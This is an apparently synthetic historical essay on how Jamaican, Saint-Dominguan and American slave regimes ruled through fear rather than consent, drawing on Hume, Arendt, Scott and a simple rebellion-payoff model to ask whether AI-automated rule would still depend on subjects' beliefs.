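# Slave and colonial regimes that ruled without winning consent, and what they show about AI-automated rule

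## Why rulers are thought to need their subjects' beliefs

Under plantation slavery and in the extractive colonies, one group ruled another without asking for its approval. Planters in eighteenth-century Jamaica, the agents of King Leopold II of Belgium in the Congo Free State (1885–1908) and many colonial governments took labour, crops or land by force. They met resistance with violence, often deliberately in public. These regimes interest political theorists because they look like counterexamples to the old doctrine that no ruler rules by force alone and even a tyrant depends on what people believe.

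Slave and colonial regimes also bear on a newer question, which is whether a ruler who replaces workers and soldiers with AI must still care what people think. AI-automated rule is a hypothetical regime in which AI systems do most production, administration and enforcement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) both argue that capable AI could end the dependence on human cooperation that has so far restrained even dictators. Slaveholders and colonial governments came nearest to that independence. They still needed people to work and to enforce their rule, but they seldom tried to win over the people they ruled.

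### Hume's guards and Arendt's robot soldiers

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the doctrine in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He found it surprising that the many submit so easily to the few, although the many are stronger. If they all refused at once, no ruler could make them obey. Hume concluded that only opinion supports governors, in military despotisms as much as in free governments.

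Hume used "opinion" to mean a belief that the government is useful, and about as good as any other that could easily replace it. He also meant a belief that the rulers have a right to their power and that owners have a right to their property. He ranked fear below these beliefs. A tyrant is one man and can physically hurt only the people near him. People further off fear him because they expect others to carry out his orders. So a tyrant's power to frighten depends on what people believe about each other, which Hume called "the presumed opinion of others".

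In the same essay, Hume conceded that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor could perhaps herd his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", whatever they felt or wanted. But such a ruler had to lead his mamluks (the slave soldiers of Egypt) or his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". A few lines later Hume added that a government is very secure when most people, or "those who have the force in their hands", think it useful. This fits a little awkwardly with his opening claim that the governed are the stronger side, since harmless subjects are hardly strong. Presumably he counted the soldiers among the governed. Either way, the doctrine that all government rests on opinion becomes much narrower, because for a despot the opinion in question may be that of a few thousand armed men.

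More than two centuries later, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1970), in *On Violence*, applied the same thought to slavery and to machines. She defined power as people's ability to act together. Violence works through implements, and up to a point a few people can use it against many. Arendt held that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Mastery over slaves was the most despotic domination she knew of, and she argued that it rested on "the organized solidarity of the masters", each of whom could call on the rest, rather than on better weapons as such. She cited the Greek writer Xenophon, who praised the city-state for letting citizens act as bodyguards to one another against their slaves.

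Arendt allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor altogether and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. She had already made the remark in *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt 1969), the magazine essay that grew into the book. She took the prospect of robot soldiers from an article by M. W. Thring, who expected them to make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". Thring was wrong about the timing, but Arendt's claim about what robot soldiers would make possible does not depend on when they arrive.

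If power simply means people acting together, Arendt's claim that a gun cannot produce it is true by definition. The empirical part of her argument is her account of revolutions. She observed that governments have always had far more weapons than their subjects, but that this superiority lasts only as long as soldiers and police are willing to use them. When they stop, the weapons can change hands within hours, as they did in the Hungarian revolution. This is good evidence that rulers need their enforcers, meaning the people who carry out their violence, but much weaker evidence that they need anybody else.

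Arendt's own discussion of foreign conquest suggests the same. She thought a conqueror could easily dominate a nation unused to exercising political power. Elsewhere the conqueror would quickly look for local collaborators, though she did not think domination impossible without them. She wrote that Gandhi's non-violence would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of Britain. She also thought Stalin's successors relaxed the terror less because they feared an uprising than because they feared that more terror would paralyse the country. A ruler who did not need the country's work would have less reason to fear that paralysis.

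### Three kinds of belief

Most of the disagreement about terror regimes is over which beliefs the words "opinion" and "support" cover. Belief management is anything a ruler does to shape what people think, by persuasion, display, threat or control of information. It can target three kinds of belief: legitimacy beliefs, that the ruler has a right to rule or rules well; deterrence beliefs, about how likely and how severe punishment for disobedience would be; and coordination beliefs, about whether others would join in resisting. Hume's opinions of interest and of right are mostly legitimacy beliefs, while his "presumed opinion of others" is an early description of coordination beliefs.

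People can think worse of a regime and still become less willing to protest against it. The political scientist Haifeng Huang found this in a survey experiment in China that used messages from a current propaganda campaign. Crude messages lowered people's opinion of the regime but also made them less willing to protest, because the messages signalled the state's strength. Carter and Carter (2023) generalise this in *Persuasion and Domination*, with a model in which rulers who face meaningful elections have to earn some credibility by admitting bad news, while rulers who face none can publish absurdities, from which citizens learn that the regime doesn't need their support.

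Coordination beliefs can hold up a government that hardly anyone likes. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explained this by separating what people privately want from what they will say in public. People who hate the regime keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, and their silence makes it look weaker to others. Iran was Kuran's main example. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah's fall, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would put it down. If Kuran is right, a slight shock could have brought the regime down at almost any time, and it lasted because few people knew how many others felt as they did.

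### When rebellion pays

A small piece of arithmetic shows which beliefs a terror regime can do without. Take a subject who is deciding whether to rebel. Let q be the chance, as the subject believes it, that the rising fails. Let G be what the subject gains if it succeeds and P the punishment if it fails. Staying quiet brings nothing either way. The subject rebels if

(1 − q)G − qP > 0,

which is the same as saying that q is below G/(G + P). With G = 10 and P = 40, the threshold is 10/50, so rebellion pays only if the subject puts the chance of failure below 0.2. The inequality is a simplified form of one in Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, a reconstruction of the work of Gordon Tullock, one of the first economists to write about autocracy.

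This calculation doesn't require the subject to think the ruler legitimate. Belief in the ruler's legitimacy can lower G, the gain expected from a successful rising, because people who think they are well governed see less to gain from a change. But a ruler can forgo that belief and raise P, the punishment for a failed rising, instead. Suppose the subjects are slaves and G is 40. A punishment of 40 now deters only those who think a rising is at least as likely to fail as to succeed. The ruler needs a punishment of 160 to again deter everyone who puts the chance of failure at 0.2 or more.

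The ruler needs q to stay above zero. If subjects become certain that the regime will fall, q is zero, P drops out of the sum, and threats of cruelty deter no one. Terror (violence meant to frighten those who see or hear of it as well as to hurt its victims) therefore works only if subjects believe the ruler is strong, but they don't have to believe the ruler has a right to rule.

Members' beliefs about what others will do also affect q. In Apolte's model, the regime's chance of surviving falls in proportion to the share of the disaffected group that each member expects to turn disloyal. Suppose G is again 10 and the regime would survive with probability 0.95 if nobody joined.

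| Punishment P | Rebellion pays if q is below | Share of the group the subject must expect to join |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | more than 47% |
| 40 | 0.20 | more than 79% |
| 90 | 0.10 | more than 89% |
| 190 | 0.05 | more than 95% |

Harsher punishment works here by making each subject wait for more people to defect before joining them, but it also leaves the ruler vulnerable to a sudden change in expectations. In Apolte's model, disloyalty dies away when subjects expect less than a critical level of it, because each person's caution reinforces everyone else's. Once they expect more than that, each defection makes the next one safer, and disloyalty can spread too fast for any increase in punishment the ruler is able to carry out to stop it.

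The arithmetic leaves out several things that matter for slave and colonial regimes, including who receives G. Tullock argued that ordinary subjects get the benefits of a better government whether or not they fought for it, so G should include only what a person gains by taking part. Most people gain little that way, and Tullock inferred that the danger to a dictator comes from the inner circle, which is close to Hume's remark about the guards. Other theorists, including Kuran, give more weight to the satisfaction of defiance itself. A rebel motivated by that satisfaction gets G even in defeat, so the condition becomes G − qP > 0. If they value defiance more than they dread the punishment, even certain failure will not deter them.

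The sum also assumes that the ruler catches every failed rebel. If the ruler catches only half, the punishment has to rise from 40 to 80 to have the same deterrent effect, and if the ruler catches one in ten, it has to rise to 400. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, say that dictators with weak states have favoured gruesome public punishments partly because horror has to make up for the low odds of getting caught.

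The sum also assumes that quiet subjects are safe. Suppose the ruler's men are so careless that a quiet subject expects to lose 10 anyway. Rebellion is then worthwhile whenever q is below 0.4 instead of 0.2, so violence against the obedient has doubled the threshold. This may partly explain why repression so often backfires. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works*, studied Chechnya from 2000 to 2012, using records of 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence, and compared conflicts in 71 countries. Low and moderate levels of government violence increased rebel activity, and extreme levels reduced it, even where the government was killing more innocent people. Zhukov's explanation is that past some point the rebels can't replace their losses, and civilians come to see helping them as the more dangerous choice. His evidence concerns wars between two armed organisations,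 and conflict on a plantation was usually not of that kind. Still, it suggests that a ruler who relies on fear has to convince people that obedience is safer than revolt, and that one who cannot tell the guilty from the innocent may need enormous violence to do it.

### Spin, fear and the choice of cases

In *How Do Dictatorships Survive in the 21st Century?* (2022), Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman, who have compared dictatorships since 1945, distinguish two ways of ruling. Under rule by fear, a ruler intimidates people and often publicises the brutality. Under rule by spin, a ruler persuades people that the government is competent and well-meaning, hides what violence remains and pretends to be a democrat. Spin has become more common. Of the dictators who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62 percent presided over more than ten political killings a year, compared with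 28 percent of those who took power in the 2000s. But rulers can combine the two methods. *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a theoretical model, implies that harsher punishment makes propaganda more effective, so a repressive ruler uses more of it. Guriev and Treisman also suspect that old-style dictators imposed official ideologies partly to motivate the agents who did the punishing. Much as Hume supposed, a regime can rule its subjects by fear while using persuasion on its enforcers.

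Slave and extractive colonial regimes ruled mostly through fear, which is why this report examines them. Six cases, most of them well documented, come close to rule without consent: eighteenth-century Jamaica, the slave states of the American South, the Congo Free State, the Belgian Congo that replaced it in 1908, British India, and a group of conquests in which the newcomers wanted land more than workers. The historian Ranajit Guha argues that in British India coercion outweighed persuasion, the reverse of what he calls hegemony. Because the six cases are extreme, they can show whether rule without consent is possible and what it took, but not how common it has been.

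The most useful difference between these regimes is how much the ruler needed the subjects' labour. Planters lived off labour they obtained by force or threat. The Congo Free State needed villagers to bring in rubber, and its Belgian successor wanted a steadier workforce. The British in India needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Some conquerors had hardly any use for the people already on the land. If the need for labour is what makes rulers attend to their subjects' beliefs, they should attend to them less where they need less labour. Replaceability, or how cheaply a ruler can replace the present subjects with other workers or machines, varied even between slave societies. A planter who could buy new captives at the harbour could stay in business with a death rate that would have ruined one who had to keep the workers already on the estate.

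## Jamaica in the eighteenth century: fear as the principle of government

In the mid-1750s about 10,000 white people in Jamaica held at least 120,000 Black people in slavery. Sugar had made the island the richest British colony in the Americas. In *Spiritual Terror and Sacred Authority in Jamaican Slave Society*, the historian Vincent Brown (2003) quotes Bryan Edwards, a planter who later wrote a history of the British West Indies, as saying that in slave countries "the leading principle on which the government is supported is fear". Edwards used "fear" to mean a sense of necessity so complete that questions of right no longer came up. If he was right, Jamaican planters ruled almost entirely without legitimacy beliefs. They still needed deterrence beliefs, because people who fear a punishment they have not yet suffered must believe that it could happen to them.

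### A workforce bought at the harbour

Enslaved people in Jamaica died faster than they had children. In *Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean*, Burnard (2023) puts the natural decrease at 2.5 percent a year between 1726 and 1750 and 3.4 percent over the next quarter-century. At the higher rate, a population with no new arrivals halves in about twenty years. Captives brought by slave ships made up the loss. Traders landed about two million captives in the British Caribbean over the century and sent some 120,000 of them on to other colonies, yet the islands' enslaved population in 1800 was only 591,000. Even in the 1790s, births accounted for less than a third of the newly enslaved.

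Buying was also cheap relative to what a worker produced. An enslaved person cost about £50 on average in the 1770s. In *Violence in Jamaica* (2025), Burnard estimates one person's yearly output in the 1750s at £16. Ignoring food and the rise in slave prices between the two dates, a buyer got his money back in a little over three years. Whatever the person produced after that was profit, so a planter had little reason to win people over or even to keep them healthy. Edward Trelawny, the island's governor, complained in an anonymous pamphlet of 1746 that planters had "a Rage for buying Negroes" and took little care in managing them. He thought many of them expected ruin and hoped to sell up and go home before it came.

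Edward Long, another planter who wrote a history of Jamaica, argued that self-interest made masters humane, since a man who ruined his workers lost their labour. (Slaveholders in the United States later relied on this defence much more.) The motive was real, but judging by the death rates, it was weak as long as masters could buy newly arrived captives as replacements.

Planters like Long could replace the people they enslaved, but this put the planters at risk, because the ships kept bringing captives who had not yet learned to think resistance hopeless. Some had been soldiers. Colonists especially feared the captives from the Gold Coast, in present-day Ghana, whom they called Coromantees. The masters had to instill fear in each new shipload because, as Brown points out, turnover was so rapid that they could never count on people knowing the rules, let alone accepting them.

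### What the law left to the overseer

Jamaica's slave codes gave white people nearly unlimited power over the enslaved. A white person convicted of killing a slave out of "wilfulness, wantonness, or bloody mindedness" faced three months in prison and owed the owner £50. Convictions were rare. According to Burnard, a free white killer could avoid punishment by saying that the victim had been stealing, running away or refusing to submit.

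From 1664, Jamaica tried enslaved people in separate courts. Two magistrates and three landowners judged the cases, with no jury until 1788 and never any appeal. One planter remarked that a court often condemned a man in one hour and executed him in the next. English judges of the period used ceremony and mercy to make the poor respect the law as well as fear it. The historian Diana Paton, whose study of these courts Brown draws on, argues that Jamaican trials instead displayed the slaveholder's private power, which would have shown the person on trial that the master and the law were the same for most purposes.

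The codes also made masters responsible for policing. They had to search huts for weapons, uncover plots and recover their own runaways. Thomas Thistlewood, an Englishman who arrived almost penniless in 1750 and became an overseer, recorded in his diary what this meant in practice. He whipped people constantly and raped or coerced most of the women on the estate he managed. In 1756, a year of drought and hunger, he whipped most of the men at least once. Twenty-eight people ran away that year, some repeatedly, and the estate lost 665 working days. The enslaved men he sent to find them were slow to do so, and their searches took up another 95 working days.

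White neighbours gave Thistlewood little help. Burnard finds only one occasion in 1756 when another overseer sent a runaway back. Several rich planters threatened him with prosecution or a fine for whipping their slaves when he caught them on his land. When a runaway called Congo Sam attacked him in 1752, the enslaved men nearby stood and watched, and one of them refused to support Thistlewood at the trial. The magistrates let Sam off to please a wealthy owner who did not want his property disfigured.

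Burnard concludes that overseers in the 1750s used extreme violence partly because they had so few other means of control. This fits the logic of deterrence, since runaways were hard to catch and rare punishments must be harsher to deter. Thistlewood had absolute power over people he could seize but surprisingly little over anyone else, and his harshness did not work very well, judging by the 665 lost days.

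### Giving people something to lose

A handful of white men on an estate could not watch hundreds of workers, so they governed through intermediaries, members of the subject population who helped control the rest. The most important were the drivers, enslaved men who supervised the field gangs and did much of the whipping on white orders. Thistlewood also played enslaved people off against each other with small sums of money, time off and permission to do business away from the estate. He protected their belongings from theft by other slaves.

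Enslaved people had belongings to protect because planters gave most workers a provision ground, a plot for growing their own food. This saved the owner the expense of feeding them and gave them a reason to keep the peace. Burnard's book on the diary, as summarised in Southern Affairs' *Mastery, Tyranny, & Desire*, argues that this property weakened solidarity among the enslaved and undermined support for the great revolt of 1760. The argument is plausible but hard to test, since people who stayed out of the revolt to protect their plots seldom left a record of their reasons.

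Burnard describes a letter that gives some idea of how much a favoured slave could own and how easily he could lose it. Caesar was a driver on the Rozelle estate who kept hogs and goats and owned silver knives and wine glasses. In 1780 he quarrelled with a white carpenter over who should make the field workers hurry. The overseer flogged him, took away his provision ground, burned down his house and sent him to work in the field. Caesar seems to have resented the field work most. He ran away and dictated the letter to the owner in Scotland, who filed it and did nothing.

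An enslaved man in Caesar's position could obey without believing that slavery was just. If he had a house and a garden, he had more to lose from a failed rebellion, because his master could take them away. Planters could therefore make the punishment for disobedience more severe without any new cruelty, and at very little expense, by first letting enslaved people have a few possessions.

They made a similar bargain on a larger scale with the Maroons, communities of escaped slaves and their descendants who lived in the mountains and had fought the British to a standstill by the end of the 1730s. Under the *Articles of Pacification with the Maroons of Trelawney Town*, signed in March 1739, the leader Cudjoe and his followers received their freedom and 1,500 acres. In return they promised to use their best efforts to "take, kill, suppress, or destroy" rebels anywhere on the island, and to send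 back any runaway who fell into their hands. The act confirming the treaty, transcribed in A Parcel of Ribbons' *Maroon War Settlement 1739*, set a reward of ten shillings for each runaway returned. It also freed five enslaved people who had guided British parties to Maroon towns or told them when to attack. Anyone who heard about the act would have known that informing could earn freedom.

From then on, the British controlled the Maroons mostly with money. Sivapragasam (2018), in *After the Treaties*, found that white superintendents gradually took command of the Maroon towns because they paid for putting down revolts and hunting fugitives. Edwards thought the Maroons kept quiet mainly because of the rewards for catching runaways. Sivapragasam says the Maroons were often inefficient hunters and objects to treating them simply as collaborators, since some helped runaways escape during a second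 war with the British in 1795–96. Even so, the treaties opened land that planters had been afraid to settle, and sugar exports rose from about 33,000 hogsheads (large casks) in 1739 to more than 78,000 in 1774.

The treaties closed the most obvious refuge on the island and must have made flight look much less promising. But they also showed that people who fought hard enough could force the British to sign a treaty. A white acquaintance told Thistlewood in August 1760 that the rebels of that year had meant to burn plantations until the whites gave them freedom "like Cudjoe's Negroes".

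### Tacky's Revolt

At Easter 1760, while Britain was at war with France, about 150 people under a leader named Tacky attacked the fort at Port Maria on the north coast. They took muskets and gunpowder and marched inland, gathering recruits. The Maroons helped hunt them down, and Tacky was dead within about a week. A larger rising began in the west of the island at the end of May. One of its leaders, Apongo, whose owner called him Wager, had been a military commander in West Africa. Fighting continued into the following year.

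According to Brown's *Tacky's Revolt* (2020), more than a thousand people took part in the revolt. They killed sixty whites. Over five hundred Black men and women died in battle, by execution or by suicide, and the authorities transported another five hundred off the island for life. Burnard puts the damage to property at £100,000.

Historians disagree about what caused the revolt. Brown treats it as a war in which people with military experience from the Gold Coast continued a kind of fighting they already knew and chose a moment when Britain had other enemies. Burnard thinks conditions on the plantations are enough to explain it. Thistlewood, who left the only long first-hand account of the western rising, described the rebels by the estates they came from more than by their nation. Brown's and Burnard's accounts can both be right, since they answer different questions.

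Enslaved people were miserable across the island, so misery alone cannot explain why people on some estates rebelled and those on others did not. Military experience and trust between people who shared a language may explain it better.

It is also unclear how far the rebels had planned together. Long believed that several hundred people had kept the secret for months. In *The Jamaican Slave Insurgency That Transformed the World*, an excerpt from his book, Brown warns that the colonists got their evidence by torture and that Long altered the order of events to make the revolt look like one man's conspiracy. Brown still thinks the risings were connected. Several other plots never became risings, and in one parish three people who knew the plan gave it away.

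White Jamaicans reacted by finally helping each other. The assembly paid for patrols to look for runaways, parishes took over some of the punishment, and taxpayers paid for more British soldiers. In 1765, when informers revealed another plot, the militia marched through the western parish of Westmoreland with drums beating to "strike Terrour into the minds of Slaves", as one colonist put it. There was no rising there. Thistlewood's life became easier too, and in 1771 only three people ran away from him. By then he was running a livestock farm, where the work was less deadly than on a sugar estate, so the patrols weren't the only reason.

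Hannah Arendt's phrase about the organized solidarity of the masters describes Jamaica after 1760 much better than Jamaica before it. Planters had long paid poor whites enough for some to buy slaves of their own. After the revolt of 1760, they also used flattery to win over these whites, who enforced their rule. Edwards observed a "conscious equality throughout all ranks" of white people, which he attributed to the distinction that white skin gave in such a country. Burnard argues that colonists deliberately created this equality after the revolt frightened them, to keep whites united.

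### Bodies, oaths and obeah

Planters also had to contend with enslaved people's beliefs about the afterlife. Many newly arrived Africans killed themselves, and colonists reported that some expected to go home after death and rejoin their families. Each suicide cost an owner money. The belief also threatened government by fear, because people who expected to go home when they died had little reason to dread execution, so the threat of it would do little to deter them from rebelling.

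Masters attacked the belief that the dead left Jamaica. They hung up the bodies of suicides to show the living that the dead were still there, and burned some bodies to deny them a funeral. In 1751 a clergyman in Westmoreland wrote that the enslaved saw losing these rites as a greater punishment than death. Masters treated the bodies of executed rebels in the same way and left heads on poles beside busy roads, where stories about them could last for years. When landowners in one district asked for a local court in 1731, they explained that seeing a punishment would cause more terror than hearing about it.

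Brown doubts that mutilation changed many minds about the afterlife. There is little direct evidence that Africans thought losing a head would keep anyone from returning home after death, and in parts of West Africa people beheaded a dead noble's slaves so that they could go on serving in the next world. The idea may have frightened English Protestants more than it frightened enslaved Africans. Still, the planters' attempt to exploit beliefs about the afterlife suggests that they didn't think force alone was enough.

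Government lawyers in neighbouring Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, were unusually open about managing what slaves believed. In 1771 the Crown argued in court that officials should rebuke cruel masters only in secret, so that slaves would go on believing that "the master can do no wrong". I think this apparent concern for legitimacy was more about keeping slaves from learning that a higher authority was willing to overrule the master than about making them admire him.

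 Masters had good reason to keep that possibility out of sight, as the events of 1831 would confirm.

Obeah was a rival source of authority on the island. Colonists used the word for a range of African spiritual practices, including healing, divination and protection against harm. Before 1760 most whites in Jamaica thought it odd but harmless, and Thistlewood recorded it with amusement. During Tacky's Revolt its practitioners swore the rebels to loyalty over a drink containing blood, rum and grave dirt, and gave them a powder that was supposed to protect them from bullets. The oath strengthened coordination beliefs by giving each rebel grounds to expect that the others would stand firm, and the powder weakened deterrence beliefs by making the planters' weapons less frightening.

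The authorities answered with demonstrations of their own. One obeah man told his executioner that white people had no power to kill him, and a witness reported that the Black spectators were astonished when he died. Officials gave other obeah men electric shocks and showed them magic lanterns, which were early slide projectors. Brown notes that this had very little effect, except that one man conceded after many severe shocks that his master's obeah was stronger than his own.

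Later in 1760 the assembly made obeah a crime punishable by death or transportation. Diana Paton, in *The emergence of Caribbean spiritual politics*, notes that this was new. Planters in Antigua had found similar oaths behind a conspiracy in 1736 but had not outlawed them. She suggests that by 1760 colonial governments relied more on legislation, and that the rebellion had shown Jamaican legislators what solidarity built on obeah could do. Their act punished people for "pretending" to have supernatural power, so it did not imply that such power was real. It also restricted gatherings, weapons and travel without a ticket, and required free people of colour to carry a certificate and wear a badge. Most of these rules made it harder for enslaved people to meet and find out what others were willing to do.

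The masters may have asserted a right to rule as well as frightening people, as Brown maintains, but there is little sign that the enslaved accepted it. The sociologist Orlando Patterson, whom Burnard quotes, judges that Jamaican slave society never gave them any sense of an obligation to obey. The planters' rule lasted well over a century without it. That rule would have been in much more danger if the enslaved had stopped believing that the whites would win.

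### Saint-Domingue and the rising of 1831–32

Saint-Domingue resembled Jamaica, with a small white minority, deadly sugar estates and a constant supply of new captives. Burnard and Garrigus argue in *The Horrible Lesson White Colonists Learned When Slaves Rebelled in Jamaica* that planters in both colonies concluded from the 1750s and 1760s that repression worked and that risings would always fail. But the Haitian Revolution, which began in 1791, destroyed slavery in Saint-Domingue and ended with an independent state in 1804. The most obvious difference from Jamaica was that the free population was divided. Revolution in France had set Saint-Domingue's white factions and its free people of colour against each other, whereas the historian David Geggus stressed that whites in Jamaica stayed united and determined in the 1790s. Two colonies are too few to settle the matter, but the contrast suggests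 that rule by terror depends heavily on the cohesion of those who inflict it.

Jamaica's own largest rising came a generation later and began as a strike. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, planned for workers to refuse to return to work after Christmas 1831 unless they received wages. Britain had ended its slave trade in 1807, so the strike had more force than it would have had in 1750, when an owner could buy replacements at the harbour.

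Many of the strikers thought they were already free, or soon would be. Caribbean National Weekly reports that Baptists expected King William to send emancipation papers from England and thought his men would enforce them. The governor's announcement that there was no such grant increased the discontent. The rumour was false, but it changed how the strikers judged the risk, because they now expected the strongest armed force on the island to take their side against planters they had every reason to fear.

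The planters refused to pay, someone set fire to the Kensington estate, and the strike became a revolt. As many as 60,000 of Jamaica's 300,000 enslaved people took part, and Making Freedom's *Jamaica Rebellion* puts the damage at more than £1 million. The rebels killed fourteen white people. The king's soldiers fought for the planters after all. BlackPast's *The Baptist War (1831-1832)* reports that more than two hundred rebels died in the fighting and that the authorities executed over three hundred people, including Sharpe.

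Terror succeeded in ending the revolt within a few months, but it did not save slavery. Parliament voted for abolition in 1833. BlackPast credits the rising with pushing Britain towards it, although abolitionists had been campaigning for decades and their influence is hard to separate from Sharpe's. Jamaican planters depended on British troops and law, and so on public opinion in Britain, where they had no power to frighten anyone. Long had tried in 1774 to convince British readers that West Indian masters were humane, but by 1833 too few people there believed it.

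## The United States South: did slaveholders seek consent?

Jamaican planters rarely told enslaved people that slavery was good for them, but slaveholders in the United States often did, especially in the thirty years before the Civil War of 1861–65. They described themselves as fathers of a "family black and white" and paid ministers to preach obedience as a Christian duty. This makes the American South the hardest case for the idea that masters could rule people who did not believe slavery was legitimate. If slaveholders there needed the enslaved to accept slavery, Jamaica may have been an exception that depended on cheap captives.

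### The mission to the slaves

Charles Colcock Jones was a minister and slaveholder in Liberty County, Georgia, where 1,544 white people lived among 5,729 Black people in 1830. In December 1832 he began work as a missionary to the enslaved, employed by an association of local planters. Over the next year he preached to Black congregations on forty Sundays and held sixteen or seventeen evening meetings on plantations. In his book *The Religious Instruction of the Negroes in the United States* (1842), he recounted the history of such efforts and appealed to other slaveholders for more.

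Jones wanted enslaved people to learn, in St Paul's words, to obey their masters "with fear and trembling", as they would obey Christ. He taught that God had assigned each person a station and would reward good service from slave and free alike. He also wanted masters to hear that they too had a master in heaven, who would ask how they had housed, fed and punished the people they enslaved. Few enslaved people could read, so teachers used a catechism, a set of questions and answers that pupils memorised by repeating it aloud.

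In return, he promised slaveholders that religious slaves would work more faithfully and steal less, so their owners could give up some of the "perpetual watching". They would also be less likely to rebel, because people who left their lot to God would be more "patient under injuries". He also said masters would learn of trouble early, because enslaved people grew attached to white preachers and confided in them.

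Jones had reason to play up profit and safety, because he was writing for owners who had doubts about teaching religion to enslaved people. Some feared it would encourage a spirit of equality, and others feared they would not be able to stop once they had begun. Their doubts are good evidence that many slaveholders saw no need to persuade anybody.

Jones expected planters to still need force alongside preaching. In his *Annual Report of the Missionary to the Negroes in Liberty County* (1833) he told them to keep up strict discipline, since "the great principle to be infixed is subordination". Twelve or fifteen runaways had been at large in the county for months that summer. He asked for a "real, not nominal" patrol to keep people "in fear and order", and wanted a white person to live on every plantation. He also wanted each plantation's religious meetings to admit only the people who lived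 there, which would have made it harder for worshippers from different plantations to get to know each other. But he thought owners had to provide better food, clothing and houses, or "we shall practically deny what we preach".

The mission reached a minority. Jones was the only missionary to nearly five thousand people, and the Methodist missions in South Carolina reported just 1,395 Black members and 490 children under instruction in 1833. Many more people attended evening prayers that they ran themselves. Those who heard Jones did not always accept his teaching. He once preached on the Epistle to Philemon, in which Paul, on the traditional reading, sends a runaway slave back to his master. Most of his hearers could not have looked up the epistle, but they had their own idea of what the Bible would say. *The First Christian Slave* quotes Jones's recollection that some "solemnly declared"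 the Bible contained no such epistle, while others said they did not care if they never heard him preach again.

### Genovese on paternalism

The historian Eugene Genovese argued in *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974) that Southern slaveholders achieved hegemony, or rule in which persuasion outweighs coercion. He took the idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who thought a ruling class could sometimes get people to accept, without quite realising it, narrow limits on what was politically possible. Genovese knew that the enslaved resisted constantly, and he did not mean that they were content.

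Genovese's argument starts from what he called paternalism, which defined slaves' forced labour as "a legitimate return to their masters for protection and direction", in a passage quoted in *Genovese In The Classroom* (2006). But a master who said he owed his slaves protection gave them an obligation to hold him to. If he had always allowed them a garden or a free afternoon, they could treat it as theirs and complain when he took it away. The Harvard Crimson's *Reviving a Dead World* (1974) describes masters claiming absolute power, slaves insisting on custom, and the two sides living by a shifting set of compromises.

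Genovese considered these claims a moral victory for the enslaved, but he thought they also made a general revolt less likely. The historian Walter Johnson explains the reasoning in *A Nettlesome Classic Turns Twenty-Five* (2001). If slavery is a set of personal duties, then a cruel master has failed in his duties, and the quarrel is with him rather than with slavery. People who worked slowly, burned a barn or even killed an overseer were still fighting over conditions on one plantation. Genovese believed that such acts strengthened slavery by using up anger that might otherwise have gone into a general revolt. He gave this as one reason the United States had fewer and smaller revolts than the Caribbean.

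His evidence that enslaved people appealed to their masters' duties is much stronger than his evidence that they believed in them. A woman who told her master that a good Christian would not sell her child might have accepted his right to own her, or might have chosen the one argument he was likely to listen to. The political scientist James C. Scott pointed out that any ideology that claims to benefit the ruled has to include promises to them, which they can use against their rulers. C4SS's *Destroying the Master's House With the Master's Tools* quotes his example of Russian peasants who refused rents and labour dues in the name of a good Tsar, saying that wicked officials had suppressed his secret decree. The Jamaican strikers of 1831 talked about King William in much the same way. It is hard to tell how much of the loyalty was sincere in either case, and the peasants' professions of faith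 in the Tsar always suited their interests.

### Scott on hidden dissent

Scott, who had studied peasants in Southeast Asia, set out a general alternative to Genovese's view in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) summarises its main distinction. The "public transcript" is what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful, and the "hidden transcript" is what they say among themselves. Slaves bowed and agreed in the master's house, then mocked and cursed him in the quarters. Because every slave had good reason to act deferential in public, a historian who relies on public behaviour will find evidence of consent almost everywhere.

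Jones, who did the most to promote the mission, had noticed this long before. He wrote that Black Southerners were "one thing before the whites, and another before their own color". He blamed this on a habit of deception, and warned that some whites were satisfied with what they saw on the surface. This meant that even he had no reliable way of knowing whether the mission worked.

Scott distinguished two versions of the claim that subordinate people suffer from false consciousness. In the "thick" version, they believe in the values that justify their position. In the "thin" version, they believe only that the social order is natural and inevitable. A slave could think slavery wicked and still be resigned to it, so the thin version doesn't require slaves to see slavery as legitimate. It requires only that they think resistance is hopeless because they expect to be punished and don't expect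 enough others to join them.

Scott rejected the thick version for most subordinate groups. In *Weapons of the Weak*, he allowed that the thin version has some plausibility, because most people have spent their whole lives within the same broad social order. But he argued that people can imagine a different order without having seen one. Slaves and serfs have often pictured the world turned upside down, with the last coming first, and English rebels in 1381 asked who had been a gentleman when Adam dug and Eve spun. Scott concluded that power constrains what people do much more than what they think.

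The political theorist Timothy Mitchell criticized Scott's earlier work, arguing that the belief that exploitation is inevitable is itself a kind of hegemony, even in people who resist in small ways. The disagreement is partly about what "hegemony" means. A field hand in Georgia in 1840 who thought a revolt would fail was almost certainly right, so it seems odd to call the belief false consciousness. Slaveholders did not have to persuade enslaved people that a revolt would fail, as long as they made sure that it would.

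### Sale, the whip and the odds

Johnson thinks the odds against success explain why revolts were rare. Compared with the Caribbean, the South had more white people for each Black person, and its slaveholders had smaller, more scattered workforces. Even Liberty County, with its large Black majority, had fewer than four Black people to each white person, against about twelve in Jamaica in the 1750s. Rebels also faced a federal government that the Constitution committed to suppressing "domestic insurrections". In the earlier arithmetic, an enslaved person would have put q, the chance that a revolt fails, very close to one, so even a modest punishment would deter revolt whether or not anyone believed in paternalism.

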